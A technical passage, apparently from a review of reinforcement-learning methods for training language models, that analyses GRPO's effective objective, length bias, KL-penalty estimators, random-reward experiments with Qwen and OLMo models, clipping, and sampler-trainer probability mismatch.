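### From sample weights to an objective

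Davis and Recht consider any method that samples $G$ responses to a prompt, has a checker mark each one right or wrong, and moves the parameters along the average of $Z_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. The weight $Z_i$ may depend on whether response $i$ is right and on $s$, the number of right responses among the other $G-1$. It equals $b_s$ if response $i$ is right and $a_s$ if it is wrong.

The responses are independent, so we can hold $s$ fixed and average over response $i$ alone. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, right responses contribute $b_s\nabla p$ and wrong ones contribute $a_s\nabla(1-p)=-a_s\nabla p$, for a total of $(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$. Averaging over $s$ then gives

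$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}]=h'(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad h'(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}\,(b_s-a_s).$$

This is the gradient of a function $h(p)$, so the method performs gradient ascent on the average of $h(p)$ over prompts. People usually choose the weights to reduce noise, but the weights also determine $h$.

Plain REINFORCE gives right responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. The difference between the weights is 1 for every $s$, so $h(p)=p$ and the objective is mean accuracy.

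Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model only on the right responses. Each one has weight $G/(s+1)$, which averages to $[1-(1-p)^G]/p$ over $s$. When $p$ is well above $1/G$, this average is close to $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$. When successes are rarer, it levels off near $G$. Davis and Recht show that a variant that keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of right responses follows the gradient of $\log p$ exactly.

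For GRPO, the slope of $h(p)$ approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the group grows, so $h(p)$ approaches $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives the same function. In groups of two or three, however, every group with both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only changes the step size, and the objective is still mean accuracy.

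### A trade between two prompts

All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that improves performance on one prompt can hurt it on another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers it on a medium one from 0.50 to 0.43. Mean accuracy falls from 0.275 to 0.265. The table shows how the update affects the sum of $h(p)$ over the two prompts. The scale of $h$ is arbitrary, so only the signs in the last column are comparable between rows.

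| Method | Hard prompt | Medium prompt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | +0.050 | −0.070 | −0.020 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | +0.120 | −0.130 | −0.010 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | +0.152 | −0.136 | +0.016 |
| GRPO, very large groups | +0.192 | −0.140 | +0.052 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | +0.693 | −0.151 | +0.542 |

With groups of 16 or more, this change raises GRPO's effective objective but lowers expected reward. The slope of $h$ determines how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another. In very large groups, the slope is 4.6 at a success rate of 0.05 and 2 at 0.50, so a gain of one percentage point on the hard prompt makes up for a loss of 2.3 points on the medium one. In groups of eight, it makes up for only about 1.3 points, less than the 1.4 this change loses on the medium prompt for each point gained on the hard one. It makes up for less because two thirds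 of the groups of eight for the hard prompt contain no right answer and so produce no update.

Davis and Recht point out that every increasing $h$ has the same optimum if the model can answer every prompt, but this applies only to the end of an ideal run. Real runs stop while many prompts are still unsolved, and by then $h$ may have affected which ones the model learned to solve. They see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to plain accuracy, but they say the practical effect of choosing a different $h$ is hard to predict when there are many prompts.

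A method that departs from expected reward may still do what the developers want. Suppose users draw eight answers and can recognize a right one. They care about the chance that at least one answer is right, $1-(1-p)^8$. The change above raises this chance by 0.233 on the hard prompt and lowers it by only 0.007 on the medium one, so these users would welcome it. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive sample weights that maximize this quantity directly.

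### Which prompts dominate training

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) calls GRPO's unequal weighting of prompts a difficulty bias. The bias favours very easy and very hard prompts equally, so a prompt the model solves 95% of the time has the same weight as one it solves 5% of the time.

Extreme prompts don't dominate the gradient, because the weight $h'(p)$ multiplies $\nabla p$, which is itself small when success is very rare or nearly certain. If a prompt's success rate depends on a single log-odds parameter, the size of $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$. The average update is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO with large groups and $p(1-p)$ without the division by the standard deviation. Both are largest at $p=0.5$, but GRPO's falls off more slowly towards the extremes.

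*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied these formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. Problems that this model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

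In the same simulation, the success rate on the initially hardest quarter of problems rose to 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and to 0.88 without it. This is weak evidence about trade-offs, because each problem had its own parameter and couldn't improve at another's expense. The division also at least doubles every update at a given learning rate, so part of the difference is just faster learning.

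Easy problems seem to have more influence on real models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports larger gradients on easy problems than on hard ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned more slowly when trained with GRPO on only the hard problems than on the full set. But after training on only the hard problems, it solved more of the problems that the original model could not, given 128 attempts at each. Any extra weight GRPO gives to hard prompts evidently did not offset the influence of the easy ones.

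The choice of prompts also affects the objective. DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards groups whose responses all score the same and samples replacements. According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), this filtering only rescales the objective, but favoring prompts whose current success rate is near a particular value makes the objective approximately a count of the prompts that the model solves at a higher rate than that. A curriculum meant to save computation can therefore change what the model is trained to do.

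### Why wrong answers get longer

GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, which divides each response's advantage by its length. Training therefore raises the probability of each token in a right answer five times as strongly when the answer has 200 tokens as when it has 1,000, and lowers the probability of each token in a wrong answer by the same ratio. Liu and colleagues conclude that training favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

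If long and short responses to a prompt are equally likely to be right, these effects cancel on average at the start of a response. They stop cancelling once the text so far indicates the probable outcome. Suppose a model has made an error 150 tokens in and will almost certainly fail. Stopping soon brings a larger penalty per token than continuing, so the model learns to ramble.

With this averaging, training has no effective objective in the strict sense. Suppose a prompt has one right response and two wrong ones, of 200 and 1,000 tokens. If the policy moves probability from the right response to the long wrong one, the downward push on the short wrong one weakens by an amount proportional to 1/200. If it moves the same probability to the short wrong one instead, the push on the long one weakens by an amount proportional to 1/1,000. These two effects would be equal if the average update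 were the gradient of a function. The average update is therefore not the gradient of any function, even though the reward and the checker are ordinary.

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5B Qwen model on MATH problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their length. On benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was no less accurate.

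At least some of the growth in response length was an artifact of the optimizer, since the checker's score did not depend on length and a different averaging rule removed that growth. This matters because many people had taken growing length as a sign that RL was teaching models to reason and to check their own work. The experiment changed two things at once, but only one of them, the division by length, depends on response length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias. In a simpler fine-tuning method, training on both wrong and right responses also led to longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

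The problem also occurs in methods with a critic. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

### Where GRPO settles under a KL penalty

GRPO estimates the KL penalty from the responses it samples. For a response $y$, let $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The usual estimate, known as K3, is

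$$\mathrm{K3}=u-1-\log u.$$

Under the policy, $u$ averages to 1, so K3 averages to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as intended. Its gradient is a different matter. Training software differentiates the formula on the sampled responses and gets $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. This ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which responses it produces. The average of this gradient is

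$$\sum_y(\pi_\theta-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is the gradient of the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. (Most papers call the swapped version the forward KL, but some call it the reverse KL.) The two versions nearly agree close to the reference model. Further away, the swapped one grows without limit if the policy stops producing anything that the reference model would write.

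Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where the policy settles. Suppose that it has a separate score for each response, as in the three-response example. The rewards change the score of $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)\bar A(y)$, where $\bar A(y)$ is the average normalized advantage of $y$. The penalty changes it at the rate $-\lambda(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. Setting the sum to zero gives

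$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1-\bar A(y)/\lambda}.$$

This replaces the exponential factor of the standard optimum with $1/(1-\bar A/\lambda)$. Since $\bar A$ depends on the policy, the equation determines the policy only implicitly.

With two possible answers, it has an explicit solution. Let $q$ be the reference probability of the answer with the higher reward. Its probability under the settled policy is

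$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\lambda+\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+4\lambda q}\Big]\ \text{in groups of two},\qquad \frac{1+2\lambda^2q+\sqrt{1+4\lambda^2q(1-q)}}{2(1+\lambda^2)}\ \text{in very large groups}.$$

Neither formula includes the size of the difference between the two rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. The table gives the better answer's probability for $q=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$.

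| Difference in reward | Standard optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

A small difference in reward barely changes the standard optimum, but GRPO responds to any consistent difference as strongly as to a large one. This is harmless when a checker returns 0 or 1. With a learned reward model, however, a difference of 0.1 may be only that model's error, and GRPO would still raise the favoured answer's probability as much as if the difference were 10.

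Vojnovic and Yun also show that when $\lambda$ is small, the better answer ends up with nearly all the probability, however rare it was initially. At $\lambda=0.04$, the default they cite from a popular software library, the better answer's probability is at least 0.96 in groups of two and 0.998 in very large groups. These figures describe the point where the updates balance, which a real run may never reach if the better answer is too rare to appear in any sample.

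Two changes together restore the standard form. Multiplying K3 by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ makes its gradient that of the intended KL divergence, and not dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward count in proportion to its size. Changing only K3 makes the factor exponential, but the exponent is still the normalized advantage and there may be more than one solution, while changing only the reward leaves the swapped KL as the penalty.

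A small discrepancy remains even with both changes. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that including a response's own reward in the group mean multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$. This has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$ in groups of two, but hardly matters in groups of 64. Comparing each response with the mean of the others avoids the shrinkage.

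The whole analysis ignores clipping, which is reasonable if each update is too small for any ratio to reach the limit.

DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, has since made both changes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) leaves out the standard deviation and multiplies K3 by the ratio. According to the report, the original K3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that have become much less likely than they were under the reference model, which makes updates noisy and training unstable. The method still divides by response length, though its reward for reasoning tasks also includes a length penalty.

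### The penalty token by token

Vojnovic and Yun treat each response as a single choice, but implementations apply the penalty to each token separately. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves out part of the gradient. An early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore the penalties on them. If the opening words commit the model to a style that the reference model would never use, most of the resulting divergence appears hundreds of tokens later. A penalty computed token by token does not count that divergence against the opening words. The ratio in *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the gradient of each token's own penalty but doesn't add these later effects.

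Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much such choices matter in practice. They compared K3 with the simpler estimate K1, which is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each token; both are correct on average. They also compared putting the penalty in the loss, where the software differentiates it directly, with subtracting it from the reward, where it affects training only through the policy gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with four penalty coefficients.

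| | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (original GRPO) | Swapped KL, token by token | Stable |

K1 in the loss adds only noise to the updates, because its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero. The developer still sees a penalty with a sensible value in the logs.

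Shah and colleagues suggest that K3 in the reward fails because of its high bias and variance. The formula shows that this bias can drive the policy away from the reference model it was supposed to stay near. For a token that has become ten times rarer than in the reference model, K1 is −2.3, so subtracting it from the reward gives a bonus that helps restore the token. K3 is +6.7, so subtracting it gives a penalty that makes the token rarer still. For a token that has become ten times more common, K3 gives a penalty of only 1.4.

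K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Part of the gap may come from the strength of the penalty, because the same coefficient does not restrain the policy equally under the two versions, and both gave better results with smaller coefficients.

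An estimator of the KL divergence can have the right gradient even when its value is wrong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2, which is half the square of K1, has the correct gradient for each token's penalty, although it does not average to the KL divergence. A developer who checks only whether the logged KL value is accurate would therefore reject K2 and accept K1 in the loss.

The best place for the penalty also depends on the rest of the algorithm. The on-policy runs by Shah and colleagues did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Yao and colleagues, who kept the division, found that training collapsed when the penalty was part of the reward. The division can cause problems when, for example, all eight answers in a group are right. Their rewards would be equal without the penalty, so the group would produce no update. The penalty makes the rewards differ slightly, perhaps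 by 0.01, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of ordinary size. The penalty then acts at full strength on prompts the model has already mastered, however small $\lambda$ is.

The proposed remedy is to compute the advantage from the checker's reward alone, then subtract from each token's advantage $\lambda$ times the sum of K1 from that token to the end of the response. In the main experiment on a large model, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and it kept the policy closer to the reference model than the usual penalty in the loss did.

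## How can training on random rewards change a model's scores?

When a reward carries information, it is hard to tell which changes in a model were learned from the reward and which were added by the optimizer. With random rewards, the model has nothing to learn from the reward. If a coin flip gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, every policy has the same expected reward and the true policy gradient is zero everywhere. Any systematic change in the policy must then come from the training procedure and the starting model.

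Most of the distortions in GRPO's effective objective disappear in this experiment. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the average gradient without clipping is zero when the coin flips are independent of the responses, even if the method divides by the standard deviation or averages over tokens. Clipping can make the average nonzero. The weights change even when the average is zero, because each update moves them in a random direction and the movements add up over hundreds of updates.

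### Gains from a coin flip

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, for 300 steps with each of several rewards, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The model's accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| Reward | A response earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
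|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer was right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matched the starting model's most common one | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matched a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it put something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is a clean control. Rewarding wrong majority answers can still favor better responses, because those answers are often close to the right ones and a response must give a readable answer to match them.

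The result did not hold for other model families. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama 3 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than any of the models, the rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

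Much of the gain comes from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those solutions were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training on random rewards, about 96% of solutions contained Python. If accuracy had stayed the same for solutions with and without Python, the increase in Python use alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain.

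Shao and colleagues produced the same shift without training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so making a behavior more common helps only if the behavior works for that model.

### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping. They made eight updates on each batch of responses, so clipping could take effect. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at sampling, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but allows those that would move it back. Within that 20% range, random updates cancel on average.

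The limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently, as these two examples from the paper show:

| Probability at sampling | Pulled down above | Pulled up below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02 (impossible) | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

The likely token can't reach its upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1, so no correction ever pulls it back down. A large enough random loss does trigger a correction back up. The unlikely token can be corrected in both directions, but its upper limit is closer to its starting point, at 0.19 above compared with 0.23 below for the lower limit, measured in log odds (the logarithm of a token's probability divided by the probability of everything else). Random movement therefore triggers the downward correction more often. Over many batches, likely tokens tend to become more likely and unlikely ones rarer, even though the reward favours neither.

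A related problem arises when rewards are informative and the unlikely token is a good one: a batch stops raising its probability once it has gained 0.004, whereas the likely token can gain up to 0.15. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes DAPO's developers, who concluded that the upper limit was restricting exploration and proposed a strategy called Clip-Higher in response.

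To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Averaged over several runs with different random seeds, accuracy rose with clipping but not without it. Two of the three ways avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, so those runs had an eighth as many updates and less opportunity to change. The third deleted the clip from the loss. Its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy.

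Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat under two methods that don't use clipping, RLOO (REINFORCE with the other responses' average reward as the baseline) and REBEL (which uses regression to fit differences in reward). Accuracy changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. In a separate test with two equally good actions and no language model, GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

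### Gains without clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on the same model. They used Shao and colleagues' settings but a different prompt, which told the model to put its answer in a box. Accuracy often rose in runs without clipping and sometimes fell in runs with it. Tightening the clip to 0.15 or 0.1 changed little. Some runs still failed, and the successful ones still reached about 70%.

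Chen and colleagues also put an upper limit on the effect of clipping. In their runs, clipping affected about one token in a thousand. At that rate, the unclipped part of the training objective for a response is, on average, at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper clip. They conclude that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal.

The bound does not establish this, because the larger, unclipped part is noise. With random rewards it averages to zero, so the typical size of its mean over $n$ responses shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while a consistent bias stays the same size. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would match the averaged noise after about 300 responses, and the batches in these experiments contained more than a thousand. The true bias may be far smaller than the bound allows, since the corrections need not all point the same way.

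The runs themselves are better evidence that clipping is unnecessary. Mao and colleagues report 55 runs, most of them on random rewards, in which no token's probability left the clipping range. Some of the random-reward runs still improved.

Chance can produce such gains in individual runs. Suppose the choice between Python and prose depended on one adjustable number, the log odds of Python. Without clipping, random rewards would move this number up and down with no bias toward either direction. Starting from 65%, the share of Python would reach 95% before 5% in about 60% of runs. Because Python solutions are right about twice as often as prose solutions, most runs would become more accurate and a large minority would become less accurate. The average share of Python would not rise. Updates also shrink as one style takes over, so a run that reaches either extreme tends to stay there.

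This simple model fits the wide variation that Shao and colleagues saw in training runs without clipping. It does not explain an average gain over many seeds. That would require either a bias, such as the one clipping introduces, or a starting point from which random changes raise scores more often than they lower them.

### Why entropy changes

The entropy of a policy is the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over its own responses. It is high when the responses are varied and zero when the policy always gives the same one. In many RL runs, entropy falls sharply early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. The responses in a group then become nearly identical, so GRPO has few differences to compare.

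Cui and colleagues (2025), whose results Chen and colleagues discuss, fitted the relation $R=b-a\,e^{H}$ between a model's performance $R$ and its entropy $H$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. On this account, a model gains performance by giving up variety, and its performance cannot exceed $b-a$, the value at zero entropy. They also derived a formula for the change in entropy from one small update with step size $\eta$:

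$$H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big).$$

If likely responses have high advantages, the covariance is positive and the update concentrates the policy further, while high advantages on unlikely responses spread it out. In the three-response example from the first section, the most likely response is the worst and the least likely is the best, so the covariance is negative (−0.46) and entropy rises at first.

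With random rewards, the advantage is unrelated to the response's probability, so the covariance is zero and the formula predicts no change in entropy on average. But in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The formula fails because it assumes no clipping and keeps only the part of the change proportional to $\eta$. When that part averages to zero, the part proportional to $\eta^2$ determines the average change.

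Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, and a coin flip raises or lowers the log odds of one by 0.5. If both responses start at 50%, either move makes the policy less balanced, and average entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.663. If one response starts at 85%, the move towards balance adds slightly more entropy than the other move removes, and the average rises from 0.423 to 0.426. Chen and colleagues prove that average entropy starts to rise instead of fall when the more likely response starts above about 82%. They estimated the corresponding quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems, and on 358 of them the policy was concentrated enough for entropy to rise. This agrees with the rise they saw without clipping.

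Lower entropy did not reliably make the model better, because a policy can concentrate on wrong answers as easily as on right ones. Accuracy could improve both in clipped runs, where entropy fell, and in unclipped runs, where it rose. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on past AIME problems, which are harder for it, accuracy fluctuated with little improvement even as clipping reduced entropy.

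### Which models benefit

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help strong models in general. Their main evidence outside Qwen-Math comes from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Both models' scores on the AIME problems improved early in training. Without clipping, the Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

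These runs show that the effect also occurs in models other than Qwen-Math. The higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason better, because accuracy can also rise when a model finishes more of its responses within the length limit or makes its answers easier for the checker to parse.

Their explanation measures how much random rewards mislead training. In a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ right answers, correct rewards would give the right answers a combined reward above the group average of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall from this amount the damage. Under random rewards, its mean is

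$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

and its variance is a quarter of that. In a group of 16, the average damage is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. A stronger model therefore suffers less damage, and its scores fluctuate less.

But the average damage equals everything that correct rewards would have contributed. It is small for a strong model only because correct rewards would also have contributed little. The calculation can explain why a strong model's accuracy is steadier under random rewards, but not why it rises. It is also symmetric, so a group with two right answers out of 16 has the same average damage and variance as a group with 14.

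Mao and colleagues tested whether response quality alone explains the gains. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had switched to more selective and task-focused data. Both checkpoints trained on the same stored responses with the same coin-flip rewards, 16 times for each set. The earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points from its own responses and 2.9 from the later checkpoint's. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 from the earlier checkpoint's responses and 13.7 from its own. Better responses helped both, but the later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so something in its weights also mattered.

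The training prompts matter as well. Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. With 32 seeds, a later OLMo 2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with two sets of prompts. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the model improved with all-mathematical prompts, but with ordinary chat prompts it barely changed on MATH and got worse on another mathematics test.

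Random updates plausibly disturb whatever behavior the prompts bring out, and this sometimes makes an existing skill more consistent. This explanation is compatible with the conclusion of *Mirage or Method?* that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the pretrained model can already solve the task when given several attempts.

The average gains in these experiments are much smaller than the gains in the best runs. At the checkpoint just after pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across 12 checkpoints from this stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

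The random-reward runs had another source of bias besides clipping. They included a small penalty, which the previous section called K1 in the loss, that has no average effect when responses are sampled from the full policy. But Mao and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, those that together make up 95% of the probability, which makes the penalty consistently move some probability towards the tokens left out. Nobody has established whether this affected the scores.

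### Memorized problems and low baselines

Qwen2.5 had probably seen much of MATH-500 during pretraining. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a generator of new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). On these problems, correct rewards gave steady improvement, but random and incorrect rewards did not. The near absence of gains on AIME 2025 also suggests that memorization helps explain the gains on MATH-500.

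Memorization can explain why the model had a right answer available, but not how random rewards led the model to produce it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This may partly explain the results on MATH-500, but it cannot fully explain gains from random rewards, because the OLMo 2 runs were tested on newly generated problems. However, those problems came from templates, and the data used after pretraining included similar exercises, so the model may have known the method without having seen the questions.

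Low starting scores can also exaggerate the gains from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven prominent papers on RL for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the official releases or standardized tests such as those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under proper evaluation. A better prompt or answer parser could then have produced the same improvement without training.

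Shao and colleagues' own data support this concern. They tried several prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including a paragraph of the meaningless Latin that designers use as placeholder text:

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers the checker could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, used in the main experiment | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
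| Placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The Latin prompt added 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards did. An increase in readable answers explains only part of this gain, since the prompt that produced the most readable answers was not the most accurate. Many unrelated changes could apparently improve the model's performance from its level with the default prompt. That would also help explain why random updates raised its score more often than they lowered it.

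### Earlier findings about PPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom et al., 2020) had already found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from implementation details that seemed minor. TRPO is an older method that directly limits the KL divergence of each update. Besides clipping, standard PPO code for simulated robots rescaled rewards, lowered the learning rate over time and made other small changes. With these changes in place, PPO performed about as well without the clip.

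Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that, with the number of samples normally used, the estimated gradient correlated poorly with the true one. The critics also fitted the true values badly, and the objective that PPO maximizes often had a different shape from the true reward. The robots still learned their tasks, since many poor estimates can add up to progress if they are right on average. Updates that follow the true gradient poorly can therefore still produce real learning from the reward.

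### How much of an ordinary gain is an artifact?

The obvious estimate divides the gain from random rewards by the gain from correct ones:

| Model and test | Random | Correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 10.2 | 15.3 | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B at the end of pretraining, new arithmetic problems | 4.3 | 79.5 | 5% |

The ratio between the gains from random and correct rewards depends heavily on the baseline. Measured from the 68.8% that the untrained Qwen model scored when prompted with placeholder Latin, training on random rewards adds only 2 points, while training on correct rewards adds nearly 10.

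Even with a fair baseline, the ratio would not measure how much of an ordinary gain is an optimizer artifact. Correct rewards also favour Python in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the model's Python solutions are right more often, so a perfect optimizer would at first make the same change. The increase in Python that is an artifact under random rewards can therefore be a proper response to correct ones. With correct rewards, the share of Python rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose, whereas with random rewards it stayed high.

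The ratio measures how much of a score increase could have occurred without any information from the reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on older benchmarks, the ratio is as high as three quarters, so most of such an increase is weak evidence that the model learned from its reward. For the OLMo 2 checkpoint, it is about a twentieth, so the reward must have produced nearly all of the gain. These experiments therefore give no single figure for RL on language models. Measuring how much of an ordinary gain is an artifact would require training the same model on the same correct reward with different optimizers and comparing the results.

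## Why do language-model training runs collapse, and is the failure visible?

An RL run can improve for hundreds of updates and then lose most of its reward within a few dozen, which researchers call training collapse. Bad critics and the deadly triad cannot be the whole cause, since runs without a critic collapse too. Much of the recent work attributes collapse to a software mismatch in which the program that writes the responses and the program that computes the updates assign different probabilities to the same responses.

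### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

An inference engine such as vLLM samples the responses, and a separate trainer computes gradients on them. Both load the same weights, but the inference engine writes one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel. They therefore add the same numbers in different orders. Computers round after every addition, so the order affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2. Most training uses a much finer 16-bit format, BF16, but even there the next number after 1 is about 1.008.

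These rounding differences pass through dozens of layers and come out as slightly different token probabilities. Mixture-of-experts models can amplify the differences because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks (the experts), and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones they select. Many developers also run the sampler at lower precision to save time, which adds error.

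The sampler and the trainer usually assign similar probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares them on a sentence that begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". They agreed closely on most tokens, but after "states" the sampler gave "that" a higher probability than a colon and a line break, while the trainer did the reverse. In training batches for a 1.7B model, the average gap was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1 in log probability, meaning the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

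The policy gradient is an average over responses from the policy whose gradient we compute. If $\mu$ is the sampler's policy and $\pi_\theta$ the trainer's, the average is really

$$\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

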